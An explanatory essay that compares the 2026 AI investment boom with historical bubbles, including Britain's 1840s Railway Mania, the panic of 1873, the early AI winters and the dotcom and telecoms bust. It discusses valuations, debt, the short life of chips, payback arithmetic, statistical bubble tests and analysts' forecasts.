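By 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and most people thought the network was nearly complete. Then good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends started a rush to build more. Each new line needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. The mileage Parliament authorised is therefore a good record of the excitement. This table is calculated from figures in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010).

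| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment, in £ million | Share of GDP | Miles open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 |

Other estimates put the 1847 peak in railway investment slightly lower, at 6.7% of GDP. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* reports that investment rose from 5% to 13% of GDP between 1844 and 1847, but those figures appear to cover all investment, about half of which went into railways in 1847.

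Railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before spending did, and had fallen 64% by October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that year that her £50 shares had once reached £120 and were now worth £20. Companies kept building because they had already spent so much that finishing a line and earning a little seemed better than abandoning it.

Railway investors in the 1840s had a precedent for ignoring warnings. A mania in the mid-1830s had also ended in a crash, but the lines it paid for later did well, and *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) describes that episode as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors. Critics in the 1840s also focused on the wrong danger. *The Times* asked in July 1845 where the money for construction would come from, and investors found most of it. Hardly anyone asked whether there would be enough passengers and goods. Odlyzko calculates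 that investors were implicitly counting on annual revenue of £60 million by about 1850, ten times the 1845 figure and over a tenth of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

Several moderate errors combined to ruin railway returns. A line planned to cost £100,000 and earn 7%, or £7,000 a year, after running costs of 40% of revenue would need revenue of about £11,700 a year. Odlyzko finds that construction typically cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue. The line would then cost £150,000 and earn about £3,800 a year, a return of 2.5%, when government bonds paid about 3%.

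Researchers disagree about whether railway investors were irrational. Odlyzko thinks they were, because share prices took three more years to reach bottom after the science writer Dionysius Lardner set out the central problem in a widely read survey in October 1846. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, argues that investors forecast short-term dividends well and acted sensibly on those forecasts, but could not see further ahead. Shares began to fall well before dividends did, which partly supports Campbell. But a railway lasts for decades, so a good forecast of next year's dividend is not much use in valuing one.

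### A small deposit and a large obligation

Buyers of shares in a new railway usually paid a deposit of less than a tenth of the full cost and owed the rest in instalments, known as "calls", as construction went on. In *Bubbles and Leverage*, Campbell (2010) shows that this arrangement worked like investing with borrowed money.

Suppose a buyer puts down a £5 deposit on a £50 railway share. If the market then values the fully paid share at £55, the buyer can sell for £10, twice the deposit, although the railway's value has risen by only a tenth. If the value falls to £45, the buyer's stake is worth nothing, and the buyer still owes £45. The company could sue for that money or take back the share. Buyers were more likely to stop paying when the next instalment was larger than the share would be worth afterwards.

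People who subscribed to new railways made an average of 76% on the first day of trading in 1844 and 107% in 1845, after adjusting for market movements. At the peak, the stock exchange listed almost 200 new railways, but their shareholders had paid in enough to complete fewer than 20. When the companies later asked for the rest of the money, share prices tended to drop in the same week.

Campbell finds that the new railways' shares were not overpriced compared with those of other companies, possibly because promoters issued so many. Small deposits seem to have increased the number of railways more than they raised share prices. The extra lines still hurt investors because they competed for the same traffic.

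### Building a line to stop a rival

Many established railway companies built lines that they expected to earn little, because they feared that someone else would build them first. Campbell and Turner (2015), in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?*, compare their position to a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two companies building data centres in the earlier example.

In 1843 the London and South Western ran the only railway route from London to Southampton. By 1850 a passenger could travel most of the way with the Great Western, on a route only about eight miles longer than the direct 80-mile one. Across Britain, the share of railway sections with no alternative route fell from 67% to 29% over the same period. Between 1847 and the end of 1850, railway dividends fell from 7.0% to 2.7% of the capital that shareholders had paid in.

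Campbell and Turner don't blame the managers for expanding. They estimate that companies that had refused to expand would have faced more competition, and they find that companies with larger networks earned better returns in 1850. That comparison covers only the 17 companies that published enough information, and strong companies may have found it easier to expand. But revenue figures for a larger group support the same conclusion. One railway, the York and North Midland, earned about 10% on its older lines in 1850 and made a slight loss on those it had added during the Mania. Its managers may still have been right to build the newer lines if a rival would otherwise have taken traffic from the older ones.

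### Debt and the panic of 1873

British shareholders bore most of the railway losses in the 1840s. American railways relied much more on bonds, which makes a disappointing line far more dangerous. Suppose a line costs $100 million and earns $3 million a year. If shareholders paid for all of it, they get a poor return of 3% and the trains keep running. If the company borrowed $60 million at 7%, it owes $4.2 million a year in interest, which it can't pay from its earnings.

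Jay Cooke's bank, which had sold the Union's bonds during the Civil War, agreed to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. According to Roberts's *AI and the railway mania*, fears of overcapacity and growing distrust of railway securities drove down the price of the railway's bonds. The bank failed in September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, dozens of railways defaulted, and the economy shrank for 65 months, which The Economist calls the longest slump in American history.

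The crash of Vienna's stock market in May also contributed, as European investors, who had bought many American railway bonds, became more cautious. But debt explains how trouble at one unfinished railway could spread so quickly to banks and then to businesses that needed loans. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a similar episode in Britain, where a boom added about as much track as the one in the 1840s, with the help of new financial devices and opaque accounts. Banks took many of the losses and cut their lending, which made the downturn worse.

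Shareholders' money financed Britain's railway boom in the 1840s, but unemployment still doubled after railway investment fell. A food shortage and a financial panic in 1847 also contributed to the rise.

### Electric light

Excitement about electric light moved share prices before companies had much to sell. When Thomas Edison announced in 1878 that he had solved the problem of lighting homes, shares in London gas companies fell, although he did not have a long-lasting lamp until the following year. British investors rushed into electric-light companies in 1882, and most of those companies soon failed. American investors lost heavily too. The historian Alasdair Nairn, quoted in The Economist, found that even the most successful lighting companies changed hands when they ran short of cash. Edison's own company merged into General Electric in 1892.

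Factories were slower to change than homes. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900 and didn't supply half until around 1920. The big productivity gains came when owners redesigned their buildings around the motors, long after the early investors had sold or lost their shares.

### The first two AI booms

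In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that a man could do.

Governments paid for most of this early research and withdrew funding when the results were disappointing. The United States spent about $20 million on machine translation before an official committee, ALPAC, concluded in 1966 that machines were slower and less accurate than human translators and cost twice as much. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to review AI. His 1973 report found that no part of the field had yet produced the major impact that researchers had promised.

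Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A chess program that considers 30 moves at each turn has to examine 900 sequences to look two turns ahead, but about 590 trillion to look ten ahead. A method that worked on a small puzzle could therefore be hopeless on a real problem. John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied that researchers had known this from the start and were working on ways to search selectively. Britain nevertheless cut its support for AI research at all but a few universities.

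Expert systems gave the AI boom of the 1980s a real commercial success. These programs apply large sets of if-then rules, which programmers draw up by interviewing specialists. One called XCON chose the components for each customer's order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan spent more than $400 million on its "Fifth Generation" computer project, and fear of falling behind Japan helped persuade the American military to spend about $1 billion on a programme of its own.

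Few companies could repeat XCON's success. Expert systems did not learn, so people had to rewrite the rules whenever products or procedures changed. Each new rule could conflict with an old one, and a system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs to check, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. The programs also failed badly on cases nobody had foreseen.

Equipment suppliers suffered first. Companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work, and the market for Lisp computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Many of its former customers were still using AI but had found a cheaper way to run their programs.

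### Why do bubbles form around new technologies?

Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), argues that each great technology passes through two periods. During installation, speculators pay for new infrastructure and usually cause a crash. During deployment, the technology spreads through the economy and productivity rises. The Railway Mania fits well, because rapid growth began in Britain around 1850 and lasted for a quarter of a century. But Britain had three railway manias, and the theory offers no way to tell at the time which crash marks the shift to deployment. Expert systems fit less well, because decades of neglect followed their bust and the AI that eventually spread used very different methods. Perez could reply that AI was then a small part of the computer revolution, but that reply would make the theory hard to test.

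William Quinn and John Turner, in *Boom and Bust* (2020), compare a bubble to a fire. Easy trading is the oxygen, money and credit are the fuel, and speculation is the heat. Railway shares in 1845 had all three, since people could buy in with a small deposit and resell within days at a large profit. AI in the 1960s had grand promises but almost no shares to trade, and no bubble formed, as the theory would predict. The theory's weak point is that it treats speculation as a cause, when speculation is part of what a theory of bubbles has to explain.

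They also think bubbles set off by politics, such as a change in tax or regulation, do more harm than those set off by technology. Railways are hard to place in either group. The technology was new, but Parliament approved the lines in Britain, and the American government gave railway companies huge areas of land.

In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely: nobody knows how the technology will make money, investors can buy "pure-play" companies whose fortunes depend on it, many of those investors are novices, and a simple story persuades them all. Railway and electric-light companies were pure plays with a persuasive story. There were also a few pure-play expert-systems companies, but they were small.

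The evidence on novice investors is mixed. Campbell and Turner's *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) examines lists of people who signed up for shares in new railways. Women and clergymen, whom writers of the time mocked as naive investors, pledged only 1.2% of the capital, while merchants pledged 31%. Odlyzko, however, describes most railway investors as new to the share market. Both may be right, because the lists don't show who later bought the shares from the original subscribers. But many experienced businesspeople also invested, so a market without novices would not have been safe.

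The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explain how prices can rise and crash without anyone being foolish. The share in the earlier example was worth $100 because investors expected its payments to grow by 4% a year. Suppose instead that growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The share would be worth $67 at 2% and $200 at 6%, so a fair price is about $133, although expected growth is still 4%. If growth turns out to be 2%, the price halves, which looks like a bubble afterwards even though buyers paid a fair price for an even chance of $200.

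*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) argues that a technology's success can itself bring share prices down. While the technology is small, investors can offset its risks with other holdings. Once the whole economy depends on it, they can't, so they require a higher return, which lowers share prices. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *'The Greatest Bubble in History'*, found little evidence of this effect in the Railway Mania. Uncertainty is also a weaker excuse for railway investors than for buyers of electric-light shares, because by 1845 railways had been publishing their revenue for years.

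### How often does a steep rise end in a crash?

Histories of bubbles begin with famous crashes, so they miss the booms that kept going. In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) began with price rises instead. They looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which shares in an American industry at least doubled in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points, and found 40. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% at some point in the next two years.

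| What happened next | Number of cases | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| No crash | 19 | 21% | 46% |
| All cases | 40 | 7% | 0% |

On average, these industries matched the wider market, which partly supports Eugene Fama's doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. But the market also did badly in these periods, and investors would have earned about 10 percentage points more over two years in safe government bills.

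The risk of a crash grew with the size of the rise. It was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. Crashes were still very difficult to time. In the cases that did crash, shares first rose by another 30% on average and peaked about half a year after the rise first counted as steep, so anyone who bet against them immediately would have had to withstand losses before the crash. Health-care shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three more years.

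Some signs helped separate the crashes from the rest. Before a crash, prices were more likely to have become volatile and to have risen faster and faster, companies had issued more shares, and newer companies had done better than older ones. Sales growth did not help identify the crashes in the American data.

Forty cases is a small sample, and some of them overlap. Eight of the 21 crashes come from two episodes, the 1929 crash and the dotcom bust. Greenwood and colleagues also examined 107 steep rises in 31 other countries, and 53 of them ended in a crash. About even odds of a crash is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for an industry whose shares have risen this much, before considering anything else about it.

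### Can a bubble be worth having?

Defenders of bubbles argue that speculators pay for things everyone later uses but cautious investors would not have financed. The Railway Mania is their best example. Parliament authorised about 9,800 miles of new line between 1844 and 1848, and the network grew by 5,300 miles between 1843 and 1852. Odlyzko harshly criticises the investors' judgement but accepts that it is easy to argue that Britain as a whole benefited. Before the railways, the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine.

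Much of the money went on lines that Britain did not need. The economist Mark Casson designed a 13,000-mile network that he thinks would have served the country in 1914 as well as the actual 20,000 miles, and cost about a quarter less to build. In *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual*, Odlyzko (2016) finds the design convincing but doubts that officials in the 1840s would have chosen anything like it. Many politicians and investors wanted direct lines between big cities. These lines bypassed the towns in between and turned out to be costly mistakes.

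Britain would also have built many of the useful lines eventually without the Mania, which only got them built sooner. Railway investment from 1844 to 1850 came to £163 million. If a quarter of that was wasted, the loss was about £41 million, and the Mania was good for the country only if having the other lines early was worth more than that loss plus the harm done by the bust. This may well be true, but people's continued use of the lines does not prove it.

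The choice of examples also makes bubbles look more productive than they are. The Economist cites a study that found bubbles around 37 of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000, but a list of innovations leaves out ideas that attracted a lot of money and came to nothing. The Economist notes that much of what Japanese electronics companies built in the 1980s served no useful purpose in the end, and the Lisp machines were obsolete within a few years.

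Even a bubble that benefits a country can be very unfair. British passengers and manufacturers benefited from railways funded by shareholders, some of whom lost their savings. Many of the Americans who lost their jobs after the panic of 1873 had never owned a railway bond.

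## How does the AI boom compare with past bubbles, measure by measure?

AI companies are spending less, relative to the size of the economy, than Britain's railway companies did in the 1840s. The largest AI companies are also far more profitable than most companies building telecoms networks were in 2000. But AI chips become outdated much sooner than track or cable, and the companies buying them have begun to borrow heavily.

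| Measure | AI in 2026 | Internet and telecoms, around 2000 | British railways, 1840s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the peak year so far, as a share of GDP | A little over 2% (US) | About 1% (US) | 7.3% |
| Valuations | American shares near their 2000 peak relative to ten years' earnings; Anthropic at about 40 times sales | Cisco at 222 times earnings | Investors counted on railway revenue growing tenfold |
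| Builders' profits | High at hyperscalers, heavy losses at OpenAI | None at many new network companies | Dividends of 7% in 1847, then 2.7% by 1850 |
| Share of debt | Hyperscalers' bond sales equal about two-fifths of the four largest builders' spending | High, including loans from suppliers | Low, because shareholders paid in instalments |
| Life of the assets | About 3–6 years for chips, 15 or more for buildings | Decades for fibre, less for the equipment attached to it | Many decades |
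| Use of capacity | Little sign of spare capacity | As little as 3% of fibre in use | Revenue a quarter of what investors had counted on |
| Fall in share prices | 12% for the S&P 500 by 20 November | 78% for the Nasdaq Composite | 64% for railway shares |

The first AI figure divides the $720–740 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026 by a US GDP of roughly $32 trillion. It includes some spending on warehouses and on data centres abroad, but leaves out every other builder. The telecoms figure is a commonly quoted estimate. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve said in November only that AI investment might soon overtake the telecoms cycle of the 1990s, so the Fed probably counts AI spending more narrowly. If American companies invested as large a share of GDP as British railway builders did in 1847, they would spend well over $2 trillion a year.

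### Are shares expensive?

Two common ways of valuing the stock market give different results. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. In September this ratio was close to its dotcom peak, according to a note by the research firm Capital Economics cited in *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%* (Ma, 2026). The forward price-earnings ratio uses analysts' earnings forecasts for the coming year. It fell over the year to November because those forecasts had risen, 樊 reports.

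Suppose a company earned $4 a share in each of nine years and $10 in the tenth, and its shares cost $150. The price is 15 times the latest earnings but 33 times the ten-year average of $4.60. The lower ratio is the better guide if the company can keep earning $10 a share, but the higher one is better if the tenth year was exceptional.

A building boom makes years of exceptionally high profit likely, because suppliers record their profit immediately while their customers spread the cost over several years. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $100 billion for chips and the chip maker keeps $60 billion of that as profit. If the chips have a useful life of five years, the hyperscaler records a cost of only $20 billion in the first year, so the two companies' combined profit rises by $40 billion before the chips bring in any revenue. If the hyperscaler orders nothing the next year, it still records a $20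 billion cost for the old chips, but the chip maker has no new profit from it to offset that.

Forecasts of future earnings can look reasonable as long as the building continues. Expected earnings growth was as high as at the peak of the dotcom bubble, and Capital Economics thought it looked unsustainable. The European Central Bank's half-yearly *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says current valuations "depend on very ambitious earnings expectations".

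### Profits, cash and debt

Hyperscalers' profits are the best reason to expect a milder ending than the telecoms bubble had, but the companies have been using up their cash. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites an ECB finding that free cash flow turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. Capital Economics expected the combined free cash flow of the largest ones to turn negative only in 2027. These can both be right, because one or two companies with large positive cash flows can keep the total positive after most have turned negative.

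Companies have quickly shifted to debt. By October 2026 they had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Federal Reserve's total is larger than the Bank of England's, which suggests it covers more kinds of borrowing. Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new bonds from non-financial companies with sound credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023.

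The ECB compares the AI boom with both the dotcom boom and the years before the 2008 financial crisis (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Before the crisis, banks kept risky investments in separate vehicles. Under American accounting rules, a hyperscaler that leases a data centre doesn't record the obligation until the building is in use. By then, the owner may already have borrowed against the promised rent. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the balance sheets of eight companies, including Nvidia and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies.

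Investors may already doubt some of the credit ratings. The bonds that paid for Meta's Hyperion data centre were rated A+, which normally indicates a very safe borrower, but they yielded 6.58%. Part of that yield probably compensates investors for holding an unusual bond that is hard to sell.

The comparison with 2008 has limits. Wang and Chen note that household debt, which was central to the housing bubble, plays little part in AI. Banks are more involved than households, and the Federal Reserve put the largest American banks' exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But that figure includes utilities and very profitable technology companies, most of which could repay their loans even if AI disappointed.

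### Full data centres and short-lived chips

Customers appear to be using nearly all the AI capacity that companies have built, whereas most of the optical fibre in the ground in 2001 was unused. This is the clearest difference in AI's favour, although some of the customers are developers spending investors' money.

The AI boom's clearest disadvantage in this comparison is the short life of chips. Owners of dark fibre could wait for demand to catch up, as Croucher notes it eventually did, but a chip left unused for five years is worth very little.

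However, chips' short lives also help to end a glut. Suppose that data centres have 50% more capacity than customers want, demand grows by 20% a year, and owners scrap a fifth of their chips each year without replacing them. In one year capacity falls from 150 to 120 and demand rises from 100 to 120, which ends the glut, though suppliers sell no chips that year. A real glut would last longer, because companies bought most of their chips recently and would not scrap a fifth of them straight away. In 2001, when as little as 3% of fibre was in use, filling the rest would have taken about five years even if demand had doubled every year, and longer if we include the capacity that better equipment could add to each strand.

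### What one year's spending has to earn

Whether the spending pays off depends on how much revenue the equipment brings in before it wears out or becomes outdated. Suppose, for illustration, that companies spend $700 billion in a year, 60% on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings and power equipment that last 15. Suppose also that investors require a return of 10% a year, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, leaving 60% to cover capital costs.

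The equal yearly payment, A, that repays an investment of K over n years with a return of r is

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

This comes to about $111 billion a year for the $420 billion of chips and about $37 billion for the $280 billion of buildings and power equipment, a total of $148 billion. Companies keep only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue after running costs, so they need about $246 billion of revenue a year.

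Wang and Chen propose a simpler condition, in which revenue must cover running costs, one year's depreciation and a return on all the capital invested. With the same inputs, depreciation and the return total $173 billion in the first year. This amount falls as the equipment loses value, whereas the formula above spreads the cost evenly across the years.

| Inputs | Needed each year after running costs, in $ billion | Revenue needed each year, in $ billion |
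|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 148 | 246 |
| Chips last six years | 133 | 222 |
| Chips last three years | 206 | 343 |
| Investors require 12% | 158 | 263 |
| Operating margin of 40% | 148 | 369 |
| Chips last three years, margin of 40% | 206 | 514 |

The revenue needed depends much more on chip life than on the required return. Shortening chip life from five years to three adds $97 billion, while raising the return from 10% to 12% adds only $17 billion. The margin matters even more. It depends on competition as well as electricity bills, so a data centre can be full and still lose money if its owner has had to cut prices.

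OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $131 billion at the end of October, or perhaps $108 billion if both used OpenAI's accounting method. That is 44% to 53% of the $246 billion needed in the starting case, and 31% to 38% of the $343 billion needed if chips last three years.

This comparison is rough. It leaves out AI that Google, Microsoft and others sell under their own names, and the extra advertising that Meta sells with AI's help, so the industry's total revenue is higher. But the owners of data centres don't receive all of a developer's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, less than 60% of its sales. Wang and Chen also describe some hyperscaler spending as defensive, meaning it keeps existing customers from leaving. Such spending can be worthwhile without producing any new revenue, which makes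 it very hard to judge from outside.

Companies plan to keep spending. If the $700 billion were a single investment, a gap of about half would look manageable for an industry growing this fast. If companies instead spend that much every year, the revenue they need rises by $246 billion each year until the first chips wear out, and reaches $1.23 trillion in the fifth year. To provide all of that, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their combined revenue from $131 billion by about 56% a year for five years.

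Actual spending may be higher. The ECB cites forecasts that the largest American technology companies could invest about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If they spent that over five years in the same proportions, they would need about $1.9 trillion of revenue a year by the end of that period.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Two months are too short to establish a trend, but if its revenue stayed flat, OpenAI would contribute nothing to the revenue growth that the next year's data centres require.

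### Tests for explosive prices

Economists have tried to detect bubbles from prices alone, without forecasting revenue. Their tests rely on the fact that a rational bubble has to grow quickly to survive. In the earlier example of a $150 share, the fundamental value of $100 grew by 4% a year, while the $50 bubble had to grow by 20% a year. If the bubble lasted ten years, the fundamental value would be $148 and the bubble about $310, so the price would have risen from 1.5 to 3.1 times fundamental value.

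The tests look for this pattern with an equation that, in its simplest form, is

change in y = α + βy + random noise

Here y is the previous month's price or, better, a ratio such as price to sales. If β is below zero, a high ratio tends to fall back. If β is zero, the ratio moves up and down at random, roughly as ordinary share prices do. If β is above zero, the ratio tends to grow faster the higher it gets, which economists call explosive behaviour. With β at 0.05 and α at zero, a ratio of 10 tends to rise by 0.5 in a month, and a ratio of 20 by 1.

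A bubble may occupy only a small part of a long price record, so researchers repeat the calculation over many periods and keep the strongest result. One version, SADF, keeps the start date fixed and moves the end date forward. GSADF also moves the start date, which makes it better at finding several bubbles in one record.

A positive result doesn't prove that prices are too high, because a company's share price can grow explosively simply by following its sales. Testing the ratio of price to sales helps, but that ratio can also rise because investors correctly expect faster growth. In 2011 the economist Peter Phillips and two colleagues applied the method to the Nasdaq and dated the start of explosive growth to mid-1995. The index was then at about 1,000, slightly below its low in the 2002 crash. An investor who sold everything then would have avoided the crash but missed the fivefold rise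 before it, and would have ended up no better off than one who held throughout.

Another group of methods looks for prices that rise faster and faster while swinging up and down at shorter and shorter intervals. The standard equation, called LPPL, is

log p(t) = A + B(T − t)ᵐ + C(T − t)ᵐ cos(ω log(T − t) − φ)

where p is the price, t is the date and T is the time at which a crash becomes most likely. The other letters are numbers that researchers choose to fit the data. With seven adjustable numbers, including T, the equation can fit many price records reasonably well, and small changes in the period under study can move the predicted date. Wang and Chen warn of false alarms for this reason.

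Testing many shares for bubbles also produces false alarms. If a test wrongly signals a bubble 5% of the time, running it on 100 shares with no bubble should produce about five signals. A report that "some AI shares" behaved explosively therefore means little without the number of shares tested. *Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) cites earlier work that found hints of speculative bubbles in the Nasdaq between January 2017 and January 2025. That period also includes the pandemic and very low interest rates, so AI may not have been the cause.

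### Local bubbles in a real revolution

Wang and Chen would assess each part of the industry separately, combining price tests with estimates of fundamental value, measures of hype and calculations of payback. They would label each part a buildout, a boom, a bubble risk or a fragile bubble. A buildout has plausible support from cash flow. In a fragile bubble, prices have exploded, businesses are becoming less profitable and companies depend on new financing to survive.

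Wang and Chen's verdict of "localized bubble dynamics" is a sensible judgement based on a review of other research. Their paper also sets out a plan for future work, but they did not run the tests they recommend.

In May, Wang and Chen saw the best support for prices among large listed suppliers, but suppliers' shares fell especially hard in the autumn. The suppliers could have been more overpriced than Wang and Chen thought. The difference could also come from how often companies are priced. Listed shares have a new price every second, while a privately held developer may go months without one, so it can look stable even if it is overpriced.

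### Signs in research papers and the press

Two other studies look for warnings outside the stock market. Chelikavada and Bennett asked whether the way scientists cite one another changes before a technology bubble. They started with highly cited papers from the internet era (1994–2001) and the AI era (2017–2024), collected papers that cited them, then papers that cited those, and so on. From these they mapped who cited whom each year. They compared how tightly connected the scientists were and how often they collaborated, and tested whether the links between research and markets in the internet era would predict the AI era.

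The patterns from the dotcom years did not reliably recur in the AI boom, although one group of AI researchers resembled their dotcom predecessors. Chelikavada and Bennett suggest that AI is either an unprecedented kind of bubble or not a bubble, so the result is compatible with almost any view of AI.

The study also covers only one past bubble, so it can't distinguish features typical of bubbles from those specific to the internet. The database supplied at most 200 citing papers for each paper. Chelikavada and Bennett argue that this limit hardly matters because most papers receive fewer than ten citations, but they chose their starting papers for being cited unusually often. Their data end in 2024, before most of the spending now in dispute.

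A newer study by economists at Cambridge and London Business School produced a much more alarming figure, using a language model to score 170 years of articles from *The Economist* for signs of speculation. Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, reports that about 468,000 of the 796,000 articles substantively discussed financial markets. The resulting index implied a 97% probability of an AI bubble in September 2026, compared with 94% before the dotcom crash.

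*AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that the 97% figure was the highest of a range of estimates. The economists themselves found that the press "cries wolf" much of the time. A language model was trained on accounts of the dotcom crash, which may help it recognise correct warnings from 1999 that readers at the time could not have told apart from false ones. The index is good evidence that commentators are talking about AI as they have talked about past bubbles, but they may be doing so partly because they remember those bubbles.

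### Have prices already fallen as they did in 2000?

In November 2026, James Mackintosh of *The Wall Street Journal* suggested that the AI bubble might already have burst. *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026) compared how far seven technology companies' shares had fallen from their highs in 2000 and in 2026. The 2000 figures run to the end of December, and the 2026 figures to about 20 November.

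| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost identical, and the wider market moved similarly. The S&P 500 had fallen almost 15% from its high by the end of 2000 and 12% by late November 2026. In both years, investors moved money from technology into safer businesses. Shares in utilities and makers of household goods gained more than 40% in 2000, and health-care shares rose 24% between late April and November 2026.

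But these seven companies are not typical of either boom. They all survived the dotcom era, so the list leaves out the internet companies that went bankrupt. It also leaves out Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are among the largest builders of AI data centres. Weak sales of personal computers contributed heavily to Intel's fall. Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 30% on the first trading day after the column appeared, leaving them down by about a third instead of 48%.

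The Nasdaq Composite has so far fallen much less than it did in the dotcom bust. By the end of 2000 it had lost 51% from its peak. By 20 November 2026 it had lost only that year's gains, and it then recovered 8.23% in six sessions, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). If the AI boom is ending as the dotcom boom did, the decline is still at an early stage.

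Shares in some of the companies that rely most on borrowing have already fallen about as far as the Nasdaq eventually did after 2000. By 17 November, CoreWeave's shares were more than 73% below their high and Oracle's about 65%, according to 金融界's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026). These falls resemble those of the indebted telecoms network builders, but the telecoms bubble had no close equivalent to the cash-rich hyperscalers.

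An important difference, according to Mackintosh, is that the dotcom bust led to a recession, which hurt companies in other industries and brought another deep fall in 2001, while the United States had not had a recession by late November 2026. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that if one comes, high public debt and renewed inflation may leave governments much less room to support the economy than they had then. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in 2001, but in early December 2026 investors put the chance of another rate increase the following week at about 95%.

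### What analysts expect next

Capital Economics has the most precise forecast. In September its economist James Reilly described the data as "consistent with a late-stage bubble". He cited high valuations, shrinking free cash flow, the dominance of a few companies in stock indexes, and a rush of new share sales, which in the past has come months before a peak. Combining several signs strengthens the argument, though they are not independent. High prices encourage companies to sell shares, for example, and also give the largest companies more weight in an index.

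Supporters of the spending can answer that demand has kept up with it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly matched expectations. Alphabet's cloud business was growing 82% a year by the summer. Data centres are full, and AI developers already earn about half the revenue that the payback calculation requires for a year's spending. On this view, companies would be foolish to stop building while customers are waiting.

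The analyst Dan Ives blames November's falls on a "perfect storm" that included the elections, rising interest rates and Huang's departure from Nvidia. Croucher quotes him as calling it the wrong time to sell. Ives's explanation fits Nvidia's rebound after Huang returned, but it fits the falls of 4 December less well, because OpenAI's missed revenue target concerns demand for AI itself.

Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard doubts that strong demand rules out a bubble. In a note on 18 November, he argued that much the same things reassured investors early in the dotcom crash, when demand, investment and profits were still growing. Nvidia's revenue is particularly weak evidence against a bubble because it measures how much companies are building.

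| Position | What it expects next |
|---|---|
| Capital Economics: a late-stage bubble | The S&P 500 at 8,250 at the end of 2026, then a fall of 21% to 6,500 by the end of 2027 |
| Mackintosh: price falls like those of 2000 | No firm forecast; the open question is whether the selling continues, as it did in 2001 |
| Ives: the spending is justified | A recovery led by the main AI companies as businesses adopt the technology |
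| Ed Yardeni, a long-standing optimist | A 70% chance of strong markets for the rest of the decade, down from 80% before September |

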